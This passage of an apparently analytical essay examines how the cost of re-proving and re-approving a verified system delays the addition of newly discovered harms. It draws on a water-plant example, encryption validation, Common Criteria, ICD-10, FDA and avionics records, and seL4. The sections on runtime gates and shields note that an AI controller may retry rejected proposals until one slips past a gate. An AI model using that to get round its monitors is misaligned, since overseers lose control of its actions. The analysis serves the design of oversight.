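
Markets with fixed costs also underserve small groups. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, studied 246 radio markets in the United States, where a station costs the same to run however many people listen. Cities with more black residents had more stations aimed at black listeners, but a larger white population did not add any and may have reduced their number. Waldfogel suggests that the same can happen with medicines, since some diseases affect too few people for a treatment to be profitable. A radio station earns money from its audience, but a plant operator usually earns nothing from the people a new clause protects, so the operator's threshold is probably worse for small groups than the station's.

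A harm's absence from the list doesn't prove unfairness. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, warn that the smaller choice minorities get in such markets does not by itself demonstrate bias. Even an impartial planner would hesitate to spend $0.3 million to prevent $50,000 of harm. To test for bias, they ask how much weight a planner would have to give each group to choose the stations that exist. They put the weight on white listeners at two to three times the weight on black listeners. For a harm list, the comparable test would be whether operators add harms of equal total cost equally often, whoever suffers them.

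The reply that affected people can help revise the list therefore works best for large groups. A small group may need somebody else, such as a public fund, to pay g.

### Whether anyone notices an omission

The certificate gives no warning, but people may still raise the alarm, as chemists did about the by-products of chlorine. The claim that nobody is alerted is therefore too strong.

The operator may also have little reason to look for new harms. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) describes inattentiveness models, a family of economic models in which people pay a fixed cost each time they gather information and so gather it only occasionally. An operator that doesn't expect to revise the list for four years gains little from surveying new harms this year, and finding one may expose the operator to lawsuits. The rate a would then fall as F rises. The timing formula treats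 a as constant, so it may understate the delay.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which an operator deploys a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The operator could add harms at each renewal for little more than g, because much of the review and approval would have to be paid for anyway. But a system would also pass if it were checked only against the old list of harms, so expiry dates help with new harms only if the renewal includes a search for them.

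### Reasons to revise less often

Batching saves money that could prevent harm elsewhere. In the table's first row, revising after every new harm would cost $4 million a year, twice the total for revising every two years. An operator that adds several harms at once also needs to redesign the controller only once if they conflict.

Waiting can also be sensible when the evidence might change. Bertola and Caballero give the example of a firm that has to pay both to hire and to fire, and so should not hire a worker just before it expects to need fewer. Similarly, an operator that lists a suspected toxin and removes it a year later, when studies clear it, has paid for two revisions and gained very little. This argument is weaker for severe harms, where being wrong about the toxin does far more damage than a wasted revision.

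Stable lists are also easier for outsiders to scrutinise. If F falls a hundredfold, the formula gives a best interval of about ten weeks between revisions, and few residents' groups could keep up. Suppose each revision takes $0.5 million worth of outsiders' time, which the operator doesn't pay for. Counting that time raises the best interval to about a year. Cheap proofs could therefore lead an operator to revise too often because it ignores other people's costs, which is also why divided costs can lead it to revise too rarely.

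Proof costs do almost nothing to prevent a list of harms from being weakened, which is another reason given for making changes costly. A certificate for P and Q together already establishes P, so an operator can delete Q, the by-product clause, without proving anything new. The operator needs new proofs only if it then installs a controller that takes advantage of the weaker specification. Proof costs therefore discourage additions much more than deletions, and the list's protection against deletions comes from review and approval.

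A company that controls its own list of harms can shorten it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the risks the company tests its models for and involves no formal proofs. In the first version, OpenAI had promised a workstream for identifying and adding new categories. The revised version tracked three categories, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. In May 2026, "harmful manipulation" appeared as a heading in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) presented as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. Legal requirements probably had more effect on whether OpenAI included the subject than the cost of revision did.

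### Protection before proof

An operator doesn't have to leave people exposed until the proof is ready. It can restrict the system or monitor it in the meantime.

OpenAI restricted its Astra model in this way in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level of hacking ability, so it paused all activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after the restrictions were in place, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level. But OpenAI was already testing for hacking because it was on the company's list of harms.

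The water plant's operator could put a *runtime gate* between the controller and the pumps. The gate checks each action the controller proposes and, if it rejects one, hands control to a simpler, certified fallback. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that, under certain conditions, the safety guarantee depends only on the gate and the fallback, so an operator can replace the AI without repeating the safety argument. The gate has to work out a whole set of allowed actions in advance, because if it tests proposals one at a time, the controller may try again after a rejection. If each harmful proposal independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

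A gate must also be able to detect the danger. Suppose dose 4 is safe on clean days and harmful on dirty days, but the plant's sensors cannot distinguish clean days from dirty ones. A limit proved by Wan and colleagues implies that if the gate allows dose 4 on at most 1% of dirty days, it can allow it on at most 1% of clean days. Until the operator buys a better sensor, the gate can protect people only by blocking dose 4 almost every day.

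Such a blanket restriction may break an old promise. If the operator caps the dose at 3, the disinfection clause limits the flow to 6, which drains the tank by three levels per step. The river can add five levels per step, so the tank may overflow. The operator therefore has to check even a temporary restriction against the existing list.

Some gates can adapt quickly when the specification changes. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) build one gate, which they call a shield, for each requirement that might apply, and combine the relevant ones while the system runs. Ten possible requirements need ten shields, whereas preparing for every combination separately would take more than a thousand. In tests with a simulated robot that discovered obstacles as it moved, preparing the shields took minutes and each adaptation took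 at most a few seconds, which was up to five times faster than starting afresh. The designers must list all the possible requirements beforehand, so the method suits harms that people have foreseen but not yet decided to prohibit. The shields in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) can improve their bounds on unknown quantities, such as the amount of organic matter in the river, but the safety condition stays fixed.

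Interim protection has running costs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Suppose a monitor in the plant prevents 90% of each unlisted harm and costs $0.1 million a year per harm to run. Waiting then costs $0.15 million per harm each year instead of $0.5 million. For an operator that bears all the harm, the total cost falls from $2 million a year to $1.1 million, and the harm people suffer falls from $1 million to under $0.2 million. But the best interval between revisions grows from 2 years to about 3.7. Because a good temporary measure reduces the pressure to replace it, it may need an expiry date.

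### What records could confirm or refute

The model makes several predictions that people could check against the revision records of regulated industries:

- Where revisions cost more, they should be rarer and add more harms at a time. A fourfold cost should roughly double the interval.
- A severe new harm should bring the next revision forward, and smaller harms that were already waiting should join the list with it.
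- Operators that bear more of the harm should add similar harms sooner.
- When approval suddenly becomes cheaper, the intervals should shorten.
- Among harms of similar severity, operators should more often leave out those that cost more to model and prove.

If operators add harms one by one soon after discovering them, even where approval is expensive, the fixed cost matters less than argued here. If approval becomes cheaper but the intervals between additions stay the same, the delay more likely comes from slow measurement, disputes over limits or reluctance. If operators change their lists only after accidents or court orders, that would suggest they respond to blame rather than to accumulated harm.

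To test this model, researchers need to know when people recognised each harm, when the operator began work on it and when it joined the list. With only the first and last dates, they cannot tell whether the operator waited to handle several harms together or the revision itself was slow. Revision records don't include harms that were never added, so researchers would have to find those elsewhere, for instance in medical studies or compensation claims.

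## Records from industries where changes need re-approval

No verified AI system has a revision history to check these predictions against, but several regulated industries do. Makers of encryption software, medical devices and aircraft need approval for many of their changes, and American hospitals and insurers had to adopt a new list of diseases and injuries. These approvals depend mainly on tests and documents, not proofs, so the records provide evidence about human review and renewed approval but little about the work needed to prove anything.

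### Security patches for validated encryption software

US federal agencies must protect their data with encryption software that a government programme has validated against the FIPS 140 standard. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the programme with Canada's cyber security centre. A vendor gets an accredited laboratory to test its *module*, the part of a product that does the encryption, and the programme reviews the results. The certificate covers one version of the module in the environment where the laboratory tested it, much as a proof certificate covers one exact system, model and specification.

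When a vendor repairs a security flaw, the new version lacks FIPS validation. NIST confirms this in *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), but strongly recommends patching anyway and seeking validation afterwards. Agencies are instructed both to use validated software and to patch promptly, which NIST describes as a dilemma.

The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, have run into this problem repeatedly. In 2007 they faced a significant flaw in their validated module's random-number generator. The flaw affected only applications running in the approved mode. OpenSSL announced that it had two patches ready but could not apply either to the validated module without prior approval. Meanwhile, the programme declared the generator non-compliant, which in effect revoked the whole module's validation. In a follow-up notice, OpenSSL guessed that a replacement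 might be approved in as little as a couple of weeks, and explained that changes inside a tested algorithm take considerably longer to approve than changes around it.

Late in 2013, researchers found an error in another of the module's generators, Dual EC DRBG. OpenSSL published a one-line fix but announced that it would not add it to the module. In the notice, OpenSSL cited the time and expense of retesting, which were a constraint but probably not the main reason. It also explained that NIST had withdrawn its support for the generator, and that the error made the generator unusable, so the lack of earlier complaints showed that nobody was using it. OpenSSL had already begun the process of removing the generator from the module, which also needed approval.

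The same notice is better evidence that expensive approval leads to batching. Validations took about a year on average and were years apart, so OpenSSL had an incentive to pack as much as possible into each one, as the timing formula predicts. Batching also helps explain how a generator with a dubious reputation got into the module, since a sponsor had asked for it and OpenSSL was working through a long list of such requests.

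OpenSSL 3.1.2, the version validated against the current standard, was released in 2023, and its certificate runs until March 2030. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 vulnerabilities published since that release. Six of them affect the module, one only in a version that was never validated. OpenSSL offers workarounds for the other five. For one of these, a timing leak in digital signatures, it advises against making such signatures where an attacker may be running in the same data centre. A newer version, 3.5.4, was still under review in the summer of 2026 and was also out of date by then, because OpenSSL had fixed two of the five flaws only in later releases.

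OpenSSL's ordinary releases fix all these flaws, but no fully repaired version of the validated module has a certificate. The approval process is the likely cause. The same developers wrote the module and the ordinary releases, so caution or technical difficulty can hardly explain the difference. OpenSSL's table does not show how many agencies kept running the flawed version, and some may have followed NIST's advice to patch first.

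### The price of approval and the time it takes

NIST's fees are too small to explain much of the delay. In 2026 NIST charges $2,500 to review a fix for a published vulnerability and between $16,000 and $19,000 for a full validation. Vendors also pay the testing laboratory. Under the previous version of the standard, NIST waived its fee for reviewing these fixes. *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the waiver as an incentive to patch.

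Waiting is probably the larger burden. By 2024 some modules faced months or possibly years in the queue, according to atsec's *The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP* (2024), and the programme was issuing interim certificates after a less rigorous review. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* put the 2026 wait for a review to begin at close to two years. In the timing formula, the wait corresponds more to L, the time a revision takes once begun, than to the fixed cost F.

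Fixes for published vulnerabilities have had a faster route since May 2018. An industry group spent two years preparing it, according to Thales' *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (2018). Under the rules that atsec describes, a change that affected more than 30% of a module's security-relevant content could not use the fast route and needed what amounted to a new validation. A size threshold is easy to apply but can be a poor guide to the work involved, since adding reply capabilities to seL4 was a small change that took a lot of effort.

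NIST is now trying to automate part of the review. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that review has struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases. They demonstrate a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form that software can help check. Because a proof certificate already has such a form, a regulator of verified AI might avoid some of this queue, though people would still have to review the model and the specification.

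### Patch releases after a change in the rules

In January 2025 FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, changed its policy on encryption software (FedRAMP, 2025). It now generally prefers a patched, unvalidated module to a validated one with known flaws, unless the provider has already contained the risk from those flaws another way. Providers may follow an "update stream" of a validated module, which delivers the latest patches whether or not NIST's validation programme has reviewed them. They must keep evidence that each new major version goes to that programme within six months of its release.

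On 1 August 2025, within months of the policy change, Bouncy Castle (2025), which develops another encryption library, announced an update stream for its validated modules and gave the new policy as its reason. This is the clearest sign in these records that an approval requirement had been holding back fixes. The announcement fits the prediction that operators revise more often when approval becomes easier, but it comes from one developer and does not measure how much sooner users received patches.

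FedRAMP's policy also aims to keep strict rules from unintentionally encouraging providers to omit encryption. A provider that encrypts nothing has no module to validate, just as an operator that leaves out a harm has no clause to prove. The policy presents this as a risk and does not name a provider that did it.

The relief covers repairs but not additions. In October 2026 FedRAMP added a note to its current rules, *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), that excludes new algorithms from update streams because nobody has validated them. Adding a harm to a list is more like adding an algorithm than repairing one, because no earlier approval covers the new guarantee. A regulator that copied these rules would let the water plant's operator fix the overflow clause quickly, but not add the by-product clause as quickly.

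### Flaws outside the certified boundary

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products such as firewalls and smartcards, is a closer parallel to leaving a harm off a list. The vendor writes a document that sets out which part of the product a laboratory will examine and what the vendor claims that part will do. Certification takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that vendors may hesitate to improve a certified system because any change breaks the certification.

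In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched more than 5,000 certificates with a public database of vulnerabilities to test how certification relates to security flaws. Of the vulnerabilities they linked to certified products, 59% became public after certification. Vendors can make minor changes through "maintenance updates" without repeating the whole evaluation. The researchers read 25 of these updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability. One fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off.

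For several updates, the vendors argued that the flaw lay outside the certified part of the product. On that argument, the certificate stayed valid because it had never covered the flawed part, just as the water plant's certificate stays valid when by-products are discovered that it never covered. The vendors' reasoning is in reports that aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the vendors had drawn the boundary sensibly or were avoiding the cost of moving it.

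Boundaries can be too narrow from the start. In *SoK*, Patel (2026) describes, from experience as an evaluator, consultants who look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can assess. Vendors can also assign a function such as checking passwords to the product's surroundings, so that it is assumed rather than promised. Approval burdens vendors, but it also lets outside reviewers demand wider coverage, and they sometimes do. Patel quotes the revision history of one product's document, in which the vendor expanded the boundary in response to the certifier's observations.

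### The American switch to ICD-10

The International Classification of Diseases is a list of diseases and injuries that the World Health Organization develops and countries adapt. American doctors and hospitals put its codes on their claims for payment. In January 2009 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule to replace the ninth edition with the tenth, ICD-10, from 1 October 2013.

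In August 2012, HHS postponed the adoption of ICD-10 codes by a year. Medical providers and insurers had asked for more time, according to Nextgov's *HHS Delays Adoption of ICD-10 Codes* (2012). KFF Health News' *HHS Makes Official A One-Year Delay For ICD-10* attributes the delay to complaints from the American Medical Association and other medical societies, which had told HHS that the new codes could cost a practice tens of thousands of dollars and interfere with the move to electronic records.

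HHS expected the one-year delay of ICD-10 to avoid between $3.6 billion and nearly $8 billion in costs from providers who were not ready, HIT Consultant reported. But the delay was expensive for providers who had prepared. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS Finalizes One-Year Delay of ICD-10 to 2014* gives HHS's estimate of up to $6.16 million for a hospital with 400 or more beds.

AMA's *It's official* reports that in April 2014, six months before the planned start, a federal law barred HHS from starting before 1 October 2015. HHS (2014) estimated that this second year of delay would cost between $1.1 billion and $6.8 billion, assuming it would add 10% to 30% to what organisations had already spent or budgeted. Its central estimate, in the Federal Register (2014) table, was about $4 billion. HHS said it chose one year because a longer delay would cost more, but that doesn't explain why Congress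 wanted a delay.

The interval between the rule and the start date had grown from a planned four years and eight months to six years and eight months. Cost was an important reason for at least the first of the two extra years. The medical societies' lobbying is part of that explanation, because they were lobbying about cost. Technical difficulty explains less of the delay, since much of the rest of the world was already well into the change by 2012, although the American version was an adaptation that posed its own difficulties.

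No provider had to prove anything about the new codes, so this was the cost of adopting a list, not of re-verifying a system. But the case shows a problem that the timing formula omits because it assumes a single operator. If one authority kept the harm list for thousands of water plants, every operator would have to re-verify its own controller by the same date. Postponing that date would help operators that had fallen behind, impose costs on those that had prepared, and reward operators for not preparing for the next deadline.

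### Delays without an outside regulator

Patches also arrive late where no outside body has to approve them. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined healthcare organisations, where staff said they constantly struggled to test and approve new patches within a week. Some had no separate test system, so they tested patches on systems in live use, and the failures caused further delay. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) adds that organisations worry that a patch may disrupt their systems, that it may not fix all of a group of related flaws, and that attackers may have tampered with it. The operator of the water plant would have most of these reasons to hesitate before replacing a controller, even if re-verification took no time or money.

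Builders of high-assurance systems are cautious for similar reasons. Gernot Heiser (2025) wrote on the seL4 mailing list that high-assurance operating systems do not change rapidly, "verification or not".

Lists without proofs can also go unchanged for a long time. EPA's first two rules on the by-products of chlorine, for example, came nineteen years apart. A long gap between revisions is therefore weak evidence that approval or proof caused the gap. The encryption cases are stronger evidence because they allow a comparison of the same developers' work with and without the approval requirement, or before and after it eased.

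Even those cases differ from verified AI in two ways. The changes were mostly repairs that paying customers wanted, whereas a new harm may affect people who have never dealt with the operator, so it is more likely to be left off the list of harms than the encryption records suggest. But reviewers of encryption modules check much of the evidence by hand, while a program could check a proof certificate in minutes. If the rest of the review is also short, omission becomes less likely.

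### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

A regulator can reduce the cost of revision by approving some changes before anyone makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application to sell a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it lists without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

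The manufacturer has to do much of the work at the start. A summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to identify the updates they can foresee and match each one with procedures for data, testing, labelling, cybersecurity and monitoring. They must then carry out the changes exactly as planned. The guidance includes six worked scenarios showing which changes a plan can cover and which need a new submission.

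The law firm Ballard Spahr expects these plans to bring improved models to market materially sooner. Testing that forecast would require counting the devices with authorised plans and the updates their makers have released under them. The guidance alone is evidence only of what FDA permits, so it can't be used to estimate how often manufacturers revise their products.

For the water plant, a plan could let the operator recalibrate the by-product formula whenever new river samples arrive, provided that the old proofs pass and the by-product clause still has a proof. A plan written in 1970 could not have listed by-products, because nobody regarded them as harmful then. Pre-approval therefore works better for changes that involve known harms than for the discovery of new ones.

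A regulator might get around part of this restriction by approving a *type* of change. The old clauses still hold when an observer variable is added, so a plan could pre-approve them for every future observer variable and reserve human review for the new limit and its evidence. A feedback variable, such as the river's organic matter, would still need a full review. FDA's plans don't work this way, and nobody has tried it for a harm list.

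### Modular safety cases for aircraft

Aircraft engineers have tried to limit how much of an approval must be redone after each change. Developers of aircraft systems often write a *safety case*, a structured argument supported by evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Traditionally, this is one long argument about one fixed configuration. Bate and Kelly point out that if engineers can rearrange a system's components, this approach requires a new safety case for every possible arrangement.

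Revising such a case can be very expensive. In *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) report that a group of British avionics companies had found in their own work that the cost of re-certifying all but the most trivial changes depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the original cost. Extending CompCert's proof, by contrast, took about a twelfth of the original effort. The two figures measure different things, and the companies did not publish the data behind theirs, but the comparison suggests that approval could cost an operator more than proof does.

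The companies wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead. Their method divides the safety case into modules and records what each part of the system guarantees and what it depends on. Suppose the water plant's safety case has a dosing module, which guarantees that the chlorine in the water equals the pump setting if the pump works. A disinfection module relies on that guarantee and on the controller never setting the dose too low for the flow. An overflow module relies only on the flow and the river's inflow.

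When chemists discover that organic matter consumes chlorine, the dosing module's guarantee fails. The disinfection module's argument needs revision because it depended on that guarantee, but the overflow module did not depend on it, so its argument still holds. If the operator then installs a controller that reduces the flow on days when the water is dirty, reviewers have to reopen the overflow module too.

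Fenn and colleagues also add a *contract* between modules. Without one, the disinfection module would refer directly to a claim in the dosing module, and any rewording of that claim would mean changing both modules. With a contract, the engineers update only the contract and the module that changed. The extensible seL4 specification relied on a similar idea.

Engineers must choose the boundaries in advance, so they begin by listing the changes they expect. In the trial, the list included new requirements from customers and regulators, obsolete hardware, and room to fix undiscovered problems. Fenn and colleagues found that many of the expected changes required conflicting boundaries. They also warn that for a small system, the savings may not justify the extra work.

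The UK Ministry of Defence paid for a trial of modular safety cases on the mission computer of a military aircraft. The companies wrote a complete modular case alongside the conventional one, to protect the aircraft project if the new method failed. They showed that engineers can build such a case for a real system, but they were still developing the method for revising it. They describe the lower cost of change as their assertion. They had not measured a saving because they had not yet taken a change through re-certification with both kinds of safety case.

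They also expected the method to reduce the need to save up changes and make them together. People in the industry thus acknowledged that expensive re-certification leads to batching, as OpenSSL's long intervals do. Five years later, *Incremental functional certification for avionic functions reuse & evolution* (Gatti, Aime and colleagues, 2012) described avionics certification as moving towards incremental acceptance, in which the authorities accept a system's elements one after another.

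### Frequent revision and outside funding in seL4

seL4 is an example of a verified system that its developers revise often. Gerwin Klein (2015), who led much of the proof work, told the kernel's mailing list that the team had been updating and extending the proofs continually since 2009 and did not expect to have trouble keeping up. The changes included new features, simpler interfaces, better performance and new properties to prove. So re-proving does not by itself prevent frequent revision. The team could also decide for itself when a change was ready, unlike a vendor waiting for NIST.

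However, Klein wrote that the team tried to pick changes that suited the existing design, because changing something central could invalidate a lot of the proof. He described predicting how much work re-proof would take as "a bit of a black art". The team tried out other features without verifying them, and some had waited for a while because they needed more work. A record of frequent changes can therefore leave out the ones that would need a lot of re-proof.

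Anyone who wanted a verified feature outside the team's agenda had to bring enough money to make it worthwhile, though Klein added that the price might fall if the work was interesting as research. A research grant funded the work on timing leaks. A harm that is uninteresting to researchers and affects people without money could meet neither condition. In the decision model, g is the cost of adding such a harm, and the seL4 team's policy leaves that cost to the people who want the addition.
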